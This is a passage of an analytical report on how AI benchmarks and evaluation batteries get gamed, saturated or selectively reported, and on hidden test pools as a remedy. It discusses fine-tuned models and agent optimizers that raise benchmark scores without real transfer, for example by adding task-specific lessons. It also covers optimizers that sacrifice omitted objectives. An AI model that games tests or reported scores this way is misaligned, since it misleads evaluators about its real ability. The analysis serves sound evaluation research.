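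The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *EnvHarness* (2026) compares three ways of choosing up to 300 practice environments for a coding agent, which writes down lessons from each batch and consults them later. Choosing each batch to address the agent's current weaknesses worked better than using the original benchmark environments or automatically generated ones. With the latter two, the agent scored 52.13 and 50.37 respectively on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported problems in real software projects. The practice tasks and the test were of the same general kind, so the result concerns near transfer. It is still a reason not to judge a battery by its number of components, since an agent can learn much more from one battery than from another of the same size.

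### Gains that stay with the trained task

Training on a narrow set of tasks can fail to help even with new tasks that are similar. IFBench, a 2025 benchmark for following instructions, uses constraints of the kind a program can check, such as a word limit. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) summarizes IFBench's findings as showing that models trained on a small set of these constraints overfitted to them and did poorly on new ones.

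Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, found the same problem in programming. They examined seven public models that other developers had fine-tuned on records of agents solving problems like those in SWE-bench. Almost half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, the web framework Django, so the researchers built three more tests from Django's code. A model had to write a missing function from its description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The table compares each fine-tuned model with the model it was built from.

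| Test | Models that improved | Median change in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 of 7 | +27.4 |
| Writing a Django function | 6 of 7 | +2.5 |
| Completing a Django function | 1 of 7 | −5.0 |
| Repairing a Django function | 1 of 7 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −0.9 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training did not transfer, though small but frequent gains at writing functions suggest slight transfer to one of the four tests. They ran each test only once and without the tools the models had learned to use as agents, so small changes are weak evidence. A few losses were very large. One small model's score for writing functions dropped from 52.9 to 5.9, partly because it sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

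The mean of a battery made up of these five tests would not reliably expose this kind of training. One of the models, Skywork-SWE, gained 31 points on SWE-bench and got worse on three of the other four tests, but its mean over all five would still have risen by 5.3 points. Premise 4 applies only when every component rises, so an evaluator has to check the components as well as the mean.

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they had trained for, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tests. This failure to transfer is striking because the three tasks used the same codebase and often required the same knowledge. But every model in the study had narrow training, so the results can't show whether training on all the tasks together would have transferred better.

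### Same tasks, different transfer

How a developer raises scores may matter as much as the breadth of the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested three automated systems that improve an agent by editing what surrounds its AI model, such as the agent's instructions and the code that lets it use a computer. The model itself, GPT-5.5, stayed the same. In the first round, each system could run the agent 200 times on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done by typing commands. The researchers then tested each improved agent on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. In the second round, the systems got another 200 runs and could use all 22 tasks.

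| System | First 12 tasks, after round one | 10 new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 63% | 50% | 57% |
| GEPA | 71% | 35% | 73% |
| Meta Harness | 67% | 70% | 59% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79% | 65% | 77% |

Wang and colleagues mostly report transfer for all 22 tasks, which mixes new tasks with ones the systems had already used. The middle column excludes the first 12. The new tasks covered different subjects, such as cryptanalysis and protein design, but were still terminal tasks with automatic checks, so this was transfer to moderately different tasks.

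GEPA raised the score on the first 12 tasks by more than Meta Harness did, but its agent got worse at new tasks while Meta Harness's agent got better. The kinds of edits they made may explain this. GEPA expanded the agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, and much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness improved how the agent detects that a command has finished and handles badly formed tool requests, which is useful for almost any task in a terminal. Both systems had the same 12 tasks, so the breadth of the list can't explain the difference.

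RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that makes the agent worse at a task it could already do. Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that developed it, suggest that this rule filters out narrow shortcuts. This is plausible because a change that helps with one task and hurts none of the others is more likely to be a real improvement. A longer list of tasks would then also help by offering more chances to catch a harmful edit. But this experiment is too small to establish that the rule filters out shortcuts. The middle column is based on 20 attempts per agent, and Meta Harness, which has no such rule, had one more success than RELAI-VCL.

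The second round nearly doubled the number of tasks but left no new ones for measuring transfer. GEPA's score on the full list rose to 73 percent as its instructions grew to 195 lines, again organized as lessons about individual tasks. If a system adds notes for each new task, a longer list can lengthen the notes without making the agent better at tasks outside the list.

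## What real leaderboards show about breadth and gaming

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers trained or tuned specifically for them. Commercial developers have larger budgets and more to gain from a high rank, so the models they release could show either more gaming or less.

A clean test of breadth would need two batteries, one with perhaps 5 components and one with 50, whose rankings mattered about equally to developers. It would also need an independent measure of capability, such as results on held-out benchmarks. Researchers could then check how far each battery's scores had risen beyond the independent measure. If breadth reduces gaming, the excess should be smaller on the battery of 50.

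Real leaderboards don't come in such pairs. They differ in age, audience and the kinds of model that enter, and large developers prepare the same model for all of them at once. Epoch AI points out that even scores on a single benchmark can be hard to compare, because every stage of running it involves choices that can change the result. The available evidence is therefore indirect.

### Benchmarks that developers publicize

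Ho and colleagues used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for gaming. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever publicly reported a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks on their list, 26 counted as optimized-for.

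The publicized benchmarks tended to be older and easier, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine publicized benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unpublicized ones that had scores for the most models.

They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. Two sets of estimates are comparable only if they share an *anchor*, a benchmark whose difficulty and slope are fixed. The main analysis used WinoGrande. No benchmark belonged to both groups, so they added a benchmark from one group to the other, used it as the anchor for both, and recorded the average difference in estimated capability. They repeated this with the other benchmarks as anchors, some from each group, and averaged the results.

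The models looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicized benchmarks. Leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress. Ho and colleagues ran a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the gap. For each anchor, they split the remaining benchmarks at random into two equal groups, 100 times, and measured the gap each time. The p-values, which measure how often random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

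With so few benchmarks, though, the test could have missed a substantial effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve around zero and the p-values count only gaps in the expected direction, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the random gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.16 units. A gap would then have to reach about 0.26 units, or nearly six months of progress, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the true effect were that large, the test would detect it only about half the time. For comparison, the ten most capable models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

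The method also misses gaming that helps every model equally, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. Suppose tuning raised every model's performance on the publicized benchmarks by the equivalent of 0.3 units of capability. Apart from a minor effect of the penalty on extreme values, the formula would fit the scores just as well by treating those benchmarks as 0.3 units easier. Changing the anchor wouldn't help, because inflated scores on a publicized anchor would affect both sets of estimates equally, and with any other anchor the inflation would affect neither.

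Benchmark age is another difficulty. The filter makes the two groups more similar, but it removes MMLU and GSM8K, the benchmarks on which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models were better prepared, and leaves benchmarks that developers have had less time to tune for. The unpublicized benchmarks also cover different subjects, including creative writing and the video game Factorio. A developer might be better at the publicized tasks simply because it has worked on what its customers want.

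Both groups contained about ten benchmarks, so the comparison is about publicity, not breadth. A check by Ho and colleagues is slightly more relevant to breadth. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the rate of progress each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The index's overall trend doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks, although this check wouldn't reveal inflation common to all of them.

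### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard provides a longer record of what happens to a battery when developers optimize for it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started it in 2023. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company's researchers had struggled to reproduce published scores, which often came without code or relied on prompts chosen to raise the model's score. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. Its benchmarks included MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

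In June 2024, after evaluating more than 7,000 models, Hugging Face replaced the whole set. It gave three reasons:

- Models had reached ordinary human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC.
- Some newer models showed signs of training on benchmark questions or very similar material. This was a particular problem with GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some developers had included in their fine-tuning data.
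- Some components were faulty. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K setup treated a colon as the end of a response, which penalized wordy models.

Only the second reason concerns gaming, and even there the training may have been accidental.

The new version had six components. Three were harder tests of knowledge and mathematics: MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and the hardest problems from the MATH collection. The others were BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and a test of reasoning over long stories. Hugging Face also rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. Suppose model A scores 52 on a test with two answer options and 0 on a free-response test, while model B scores 40 and 10. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, with results below chance counted as zero,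 B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

Replacing the components was a rough test of the old scores. Hugging Face said the ranks of five of the old top ten stayed fairly stable. Some models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on the MATH problems, as one would expect if their GSM8K gains were specific to that benchmark. But MATH consists of competition problems, which a model could fail even if it had really mastered grade-school arithmetic. Hugging Face also found that many of the models it had evaluated got little use from the community. Some top models were experiments that had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging with other models.

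Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. The leaderboard's history suggests that a handful of components covering different subjects won't stay informative for long. It doesn't show whether 30 components would have lasted longer, because Hugging Face changed the components without making the battery much broader.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

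Artificial Analysis has also relied mostly on replacement. Its Intelligence Index dates from January 2024 and reached version 5, its fourth major revision, in October 2026. The table shows the changes during 2026 listed on its methodology page, excluding new editions of existing components.

| Version | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false claims), CritPt (physics research) |
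| 4.1 (June) | IFBench (following instructions) | None |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (business projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3 (September) | τ³-Banking (customer service) | AutomationBench-AA (office software) |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents) | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) |

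AIME 2025 joined the index in August 2025 and left five months later, and τ³-Banking lasted about three months. Only four of the ten components in version 4.0 have successors in version 5, and all four were changed. The total fell from ten to nine, so the index became slightly narrower in a year when preventing gaming was one of its stated aims.

The reasons for these changes varied. VentureBeat noted that AI companies' marketing had long cited the three benchmarks removed in January. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the June replacements would better separate the leading models. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond because the benchmark had become saturated, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40 percent to make the index harder to game. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided it could no longer wait because progress was too fast.

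Version 5 raised the private share to 60 percent. The company also removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become public or were too easy. It removed easy questions from CritPt too, after testing seven leading models five times on each of its 70 questions and finding 30 that all seven solved every time. Removing easy questions spreads out the scores, but it doesn't prevent anyone from targeting the questions that remain.

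If developers of open-weight models had tuned harder for public tests than proprietary developers had, the move to private tests should have widened the gap between their models. The gap did widen, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, but greater difficulty probably explains more of the change than secrecy does. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap was widest on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a revised set of very hard academic questions, neither of which belongs to the private 60 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond. These tests make up 15 and 10 percent of the index, so together they account for about 7 of the 12 points.

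The two coding components fit the gaming explanation better. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on the public benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 percent. On the private benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, no open-weight model scored above 28 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent. Targeting the public benchmark would produce this pattern, but the tasks also differ. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change to it, and a model could be better at one kind of task than the other without any tuning for the test.

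### Saturation without gaming

A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer distinguish the best models. A test of simple arithmetic, for example, becomes saturated without any gaming once every model has learned arithmetic. If one developer trains on the test questions and pulls 15 points ahead, the benchmark has been gamed but isn't saturated.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by that gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is

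exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues found values of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of test questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90 percent on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. Their method treats the benchmark as having only 100 questions, which gives an index of 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero. Only 18 percent of the 60 benchmarks fell into the same category, out of five, under both methods, though the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.92.

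A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9 percent among those less than two years old to 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation measure depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

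Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and they warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would have shown a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). Secrecy is meant to keep developers from training on the questions, and it can do that without slowing saturation, because a private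 test also becomes saturated when models get better at what it measures.

They suggest that broad collections such as BIG-bench limit narrow overfitting. This is a general observation rather than a result of their analysis, which excluded BIG-bench because its leaderboard was out of date.

Saturation makes a battery easier to game. A saturated component still counts toward the battery's size but no longer separates the best models. If five of a battery's ten components are saturated, the other five determine which model comes first, and a developer trying to overtake a rival can concentrate on those. Evaluators therefore have to replace saturated components to keep a battery as broad as it appears.

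### Choosing which results to publish

In the examples so far, a fixed list of components determined each model's score, but developers choose which benchmarks to mention in their own announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identifies 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16 percent.

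A developer can exploit this freedom without any training. Suppose a model's scores on 40 benchmarks scatter around its rivals' average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model is no better than average overall. If the developer publishes only the eight best results, the model will look about 7 points better than average. With only ten benchmarks to choose from, the best eight would make it look less than 2 points better. When the developer does the choosing, a larger pool of benchmarks therefore makes the result more misleading, the opposite of what breadth is meant to do, even if every published score is accurate. This is selection by score, like releasing the luckiest of twenty model versions, except that the developer selects tests instead of models.

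Developers can add benchmarks to the pool themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to evaluate its own model, more than half of them from 2025. Ten came from OpenAI. Developers also described the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A collection of overlapping tests can therefore look like evidence of many separate abilities.

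Baack and colleagues saw only what each announcement included, so the figures don't prove that developers hid bad results. The variety also has innocent explanations, since some of the releases were models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot, and a benchmark published in November had little time to spread. Still, Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standard measurements than as flexible material for a story of progress.

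Agreeing on a list of benchmarks would not be enough, because developers also choose how to run them. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the benchmark tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in early September 2026. Each developer tested its own model but took many of its rivals' scores from leaderboards or from other companies' announcements. Marie doesn't object to reusing scores in itself, but warns that a new model may get the latest software and the most generous settings, while its rivals' scores come from older or less favorable tests.

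Anthropic reported AutomationBench scores of 26.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3 and 46.7 percent for the same two models. Meta's score for each model was more than 23 points higher than Anthropic's, but the two models were at most about 7 points apart in either company's results. Marie attributes such discrepancies to differences in the benchmark's version, the scoring, the time limits or the *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

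When an outside evaluator runs every model on every component under the same conditions, developers can't choose which components to report or how to run them. This is a strong argument for batteries like HELM and the Intelligence Index, though it depends more on the list of components being fixed and complete than on its length. Developers can still choose which index to quote, and that can matter a good deal. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in one version of the Intelligence Index and 12 points behind in the next.

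## Tasks missing from the list, and tests drawn from a hidden pool

An outside evaluator who runs every component under the same conditions still tests only the listed tasks. Even a perfect aggregate score is evidence about an omitted task only if that task requires some ability that the listed tasks also require.

### Whether a finite list can represent general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can represent general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots, and a door labeled "Everything Else" leads outside.

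Benchmarks that people treat as general can also have gaps. GLUE's designers chose tasks from colleagues' suggestions and filtered them partly for practical reasons such as licensing. GLUE left out pragmatics, or how context affects meaning, and did not handle negation properly. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that was built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 percent of images came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India.

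Raji and colleagues don't think a longer list is the answer. They write that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". A 2020 version of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* makes the point more generally: "A large closed problem is not an open problem". Designers always choose what to include from some point of view, and new tasks keep appearing.

One reply is that a sample can be useful without being complete. A pollster can estimate a country's views from a thousand people. A customer who draws 400 tasks at random from its own work, and marks each as passed or failed, can estimate a model's overall success rate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, whether it has ten thousand tasks or ten million.

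A poll works because the pollster chooses people at random from a known population. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that matter, and designers of evaluation batteries don't choose benchmarks at random. Developers also know in advance which benchmarks a battery includes, as if a politician knew which thousand voters the pollster would call.

The reply is therefore strongest for a defined population of tasks, such as one law firm's work, and Raji and colleagues would probably accept it there. They recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope, and suggest methods such as audits, adversarial tests and error analysis for broader questions. In the 2020 version, they also grant that large benchmarks like ImageNet predict performance on other benchmarks quite well, because a large dataset is likely to overlap with them.

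### What can happen to omitted abilities

Leaving an ability off the list can make it worse as well as hide it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a system that acts on a person's behalf. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them. The attributes are subject to a shared limit, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another.

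Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The system's value to its designer is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If each attribute starts at 5, the total value is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality will raise each of them to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. The sum of those two rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

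Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as any of an omitted attribute is left, the system can trade it for more of an attribute the objective includes. They also prove that, under further conditions, the person eventually becomes worse off than at the start, however carefully that person chose the J attributes.

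For a battery, the attributes are abilities and the shared limit is a model's capacity or a developer's budget. The conditions then fit only partly:

- **The shared limit must bind.** LLaMA-2 7B did get worse at coding when Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 benchmarks. But general training can raise listed and unlisted abilities together, and developers' budgets have been growing.
- **Extreme trade-offs must be bad.** Pushing any attribute far enough has to be either impossible or undesirable overall. This is plausible, since brilliant mathematics doesn't make up for incompetence at everything else.
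- **An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.** A score can't go below zero, but the harm from a bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, can be much greater than the benefit of a good one.
- **The optimization must continue to its limit.** A developer stops when another point isn't worth the cost.

A suitable objective can bring real gains even if it is incomplete, provided the system leaves the omitted attributes as they were. The person can also keep revising the objective to include whichever attributes currently bring the most value per unit of the limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. An evaluator with a short list of tasks might therefore do well by updating it often.

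### Who knows which tasks

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. Let F be the set of all tasks and μ(f) be task f's share of the tasks' total importance to society. The evaluator wants the model with the highest average performance on F, weighted by μ.

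Suppose F contains eight equally important tasks. The evaluator knows about four of them. The developer knows about those four and two more, perhaps from its users' complaints. Nobody has thought of the last two.

In this game, the evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer, who cares only about the score, then builds a model. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

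If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of its four tasks, the developer has no reason to prepare for the other four. Tune-before-test wouldn't change this, because the evaluator can't give models equal preparation for a task it doesn't know about. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, any fixed published list can fail to produce the best model for society.

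The proof starts with any published list of tasks and a model that does not get the top score on it. It then adds an unlisted task that this model excels at and that is valuable enough to outweigh everything on the list. Society would be best off with this model, but the developer builds one with a higher score.

The proof constructs a case in which the omitted task contributes more than twice what any model could achieve on all the listed tasks together. If every task had scores from 0 to 1 and one model could do all the listed tasks perfectly, the omitted task would need more than two thirds of the total weight. The theorem shows that no fixed list is safe in every conceivable case, but it doesn't show that any real battery fails badly.

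Smaller omissions can still do some harm. Let B be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. If the list weights its tasks correctly, the developer does as well as possible on that part of F, and only the omitted tasks can cause a loss. The loss is therefore at most B times their share of the total weight. This is 0.05B if the omitted tasks carry 5 percent of the weight, and 0.5B in the example with four of eight tasks.

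### How a hidden pool widens preparation

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep its pool of tasks secret and draw one at random after the developer has built its model. The developer must guess what the pool contains, and π̃(f) is the probability it assigns to task f being drawn. Its best response is to maximize its average performance weighted by π̃, which means preparing for every task it thinks might come up.

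The evaluator gets the developer to use more of its own knowledge by withholding some of what the evaluator knows. In the example, the developer might consider all six tasks it knows equally likely to be tested. It would then prepare for all six instead of four, including two that the evaluator has never heard of.

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4B · TV(μ, π̃).

TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. It is 0 if the developer's beliefs match society's needs exactly and 1 if they have no task in common. In the example, six tasks each have a weight of 1/6 in π̃ and 1/8 in μ, and the other two each have a weight of 0 in π̃ and 1/8 in μ. The absolute differences add up to 1/2, so TV is 1/4 and the bound is B.

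The loss can never exceed B, so the general bound is uninformative once TV reaches one quarter, as it does in this example. The simpler argument about omitted weight gives a tighter bound here. Only the two tasks that nobody knows can cause a loss, so the loss is at most 0.25B, compared with 0.5B for the published list. Hiding the pool therefore halves the worst possible loss in this case.

The benefit comes more from secrecy than from the random draw. A developer who knew the four tasks in the pool would prepare only for those, and their expected score on a randomly drawn task would equal their average across all four. The random draw helps by letting the evaluator publish a score without revealing the whole pool.

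The evaluator has to hide the kinds of task it might use as well as the questions. Artificial Analysis keeps many of the Intelligence Index's questions private but describes every component publicly, so a developer has little reason to prepare for a kind of task the index clearly doesn't include.

Another weakness of a hidden pool is that its effect depends on what the developer believes is in it. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only four of the six tasks will ignore the other two. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on beliefs that can't always be measured. Secrecy also can't encourage developers to prepare for tasks that neither they nor the evaluator have thought of.

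### Earlier versions of the idea

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 recommended hiding the content of civil service examinations. Candidates would then have to study everything, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

When a composite score has public weights, people can target its components one at a time, even if it combines several kinds of measure. The magazine U.S. News ranked law schools by reputation (40 percent), selectivity (25 percent), graduates' job placement (20 percent) and faculty resources (15 percent). Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

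In one formal model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier. The employer wants balanced effort, so it announces two possible pay formulas, each giving more weight to a different task, and flips a coin to choose between them after the worker has finished.

Suppose a developer can use the same effort to gain 10 points on one benchmark or 4.5 points on each of two. A coin flip will then decide which benchmark earns the developer $1 million per point, and the other will earn nothing. Specializing brings in either $10 million or nothing, an average of $5 million, while splitting the effort brings in $4.5 million for certain. A developer that dislikes risk enough will split its effort, even though it knows what both benchmarks are.

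Ederer and colleagues therefore rely on the worker's dislike of risk, whereas Truong and colleagues assume a developer who doesn't mind risk and rely on its ignorance of the pool. The employer must pay the worker more to accept the risk of the coin flip. A transparent contract is better if the worker has no private information about which task is easier, if the worker dislikes risk too little to put effort into both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. An opaque contract is better in some other cases, such as when the worker finds one task only slightly easier. Nobody knows how much leading AI developers dislike this kind of risk, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

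Around 2011, researchers often tested learning programs in a single simulated environment, such as Mountain Car. A designer who already knew the best solution could build it into the program and beat every program that actually learned. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) brought random tests to AI research in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed drawing many test environments from a distribution. In one competition task, a program had to hover a helicopter in an unknown wind that changed from trial to trial.

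Whiteson and colleagues tested this with a program that adjusted itself to the range of its sensor readings. After tuning it on 25 random environments, they ran it on 100 new ones from each of three families. It clearly beat a version with one fixed range for all environments, and roughly matched a version that received the correct range each time. In a single known environment, a designer could have entered the right range, so adapting would have shown no advantage. They acknowledge that they designed the experiment to favor adaptation.

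*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later confirmed the problem in modern systems. It used CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically, to test programs on levels they had not trained on. The programs became too specialized to their training levels, and they needed far more training levels to generalize well than earlier work had used.

Whiteson and colleagues distinguish between an open version of their method, in which designers know the distribution of test environments but not which ones will be drawn, and a secret version, in which they don't know the distribution either. The open version discourages memorizing particular environments, but designers can still tailor a program to the distribution. The secret version prevents such tailoring but requires a neutral, trusted third party. They thought the secret version could work for a competition held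 at one time but was probably infeasible for comparing programs over the years, because the distribution would have to stay secret throughout.

### Noise, leakage and renewal

AI leaderboards have this problem because new models arrive every month. A score based on one task is very noisy, but if the evaluator uses many tasks and publishes them, developers soon learn what is in the pool.

Truong and colleagues analyze what happens when the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and then reveals them. The variance of the score is

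(σ²/k) · (N − k)/(N − 1),

where N is the size of the pool and σ² is the variance of the model's scores across its tasks. The variance falls as k grows, and reaches zero when the evaluator uses the whole pool.

To analyze leakage, they assume that the developer knows all of F and starts with beliefs that match society's needs. With each revealed task, its beliefs move toward the evaluator's narrower pool. After n tasks, counting repeats, the observed tasks have a weight of n/(n + |F|) in the developer's beliefs, where |F| is the total number of tasks. The loss is then at most

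4B · n/(n + |F|).

With 400 tasks and 100 revealed, the fraction is 100/500 and the bound is 0.8B. As before, the bound is uninformative once the fraction passes one quarter, which happens at the 134th revealed task. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer rules out the maximum loss, though the developer may still not have learned enough to cause it.

The table shows the trade-off for a pool of 90 tasks out of 400, assuming a model's scores on the 90 have a standard deviation of 30 points.

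| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Full rounds before the leakage bound exceeds B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 133 |
| 10 | 9 points | 13 |
| 40 | 3.6 points | 3 |

An evaluator with monthly rounds could draw 10 tasks at a time for about a year, but couldn't reliably distinguish models whose scores differ by a few points. If every model in a round gets the same tasks and finds the same ones hard, comparisons within that round are more precise than the table suggests, though comparisons between rounds are not.

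Renewing the pool can ease the trade-off. In the model, the evaluator looks for gaps in its pool before each round and shifts a share ρ of the pool's weight toward tasks near a gap. Old observations then lose their value to the developer, whose useful knowledge levels off at the equivalent of about k/ρ tasks. With k = 10 tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 100 tasks, so the leakage bound stops rising at 0.8B. If ρ is only 0.02, the limit is 500 tasks and the bound is useless.

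Developers can still prepare for a test if its questions are new but of the same kind. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds private tests from recent research papers and makes new ones from six-month batches of papers. This protects against training on the test questions, but the tests all cover the same eight fields and use the same three question formats, so a developer can practice on older papers.

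Finding real gaps is harder than writing new questions. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators use incident reports, audits and users' complaints to find them. In one version of the model, users encounter all tasks equally often and complain more when performance is worse, so the largest gaps attract the most complaints. Relying on complaints would miss failures that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong legal citation. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

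### A simulation with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They took 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions and used a form of factor analysis to estimate how much each question depended on eight underlying skills. They then built a universe of 400 tasks from these questions.

The evaluator could see only four of the eight skills. It knew about the 90 tasks that depended only on those four, but not the 310 that needed at least one of the others. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills, so improving one left less for the others. Society's ideal was an equal balance of all eight.

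When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the four visible skills, and publishing more of the 90 tasks did not fix this. When the tests were drawn from a hidden pool, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on came close to the ideal. Knowledge and sample tasks were largely complementary, so a developer who lacked either stayed well short of the ideal.

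In a second simulation with 200 rounds, the loss grew steadily if the evaluator never renewed its pool, and grew faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With renewal, the loss rose at first and then declined. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and renewing the pool slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

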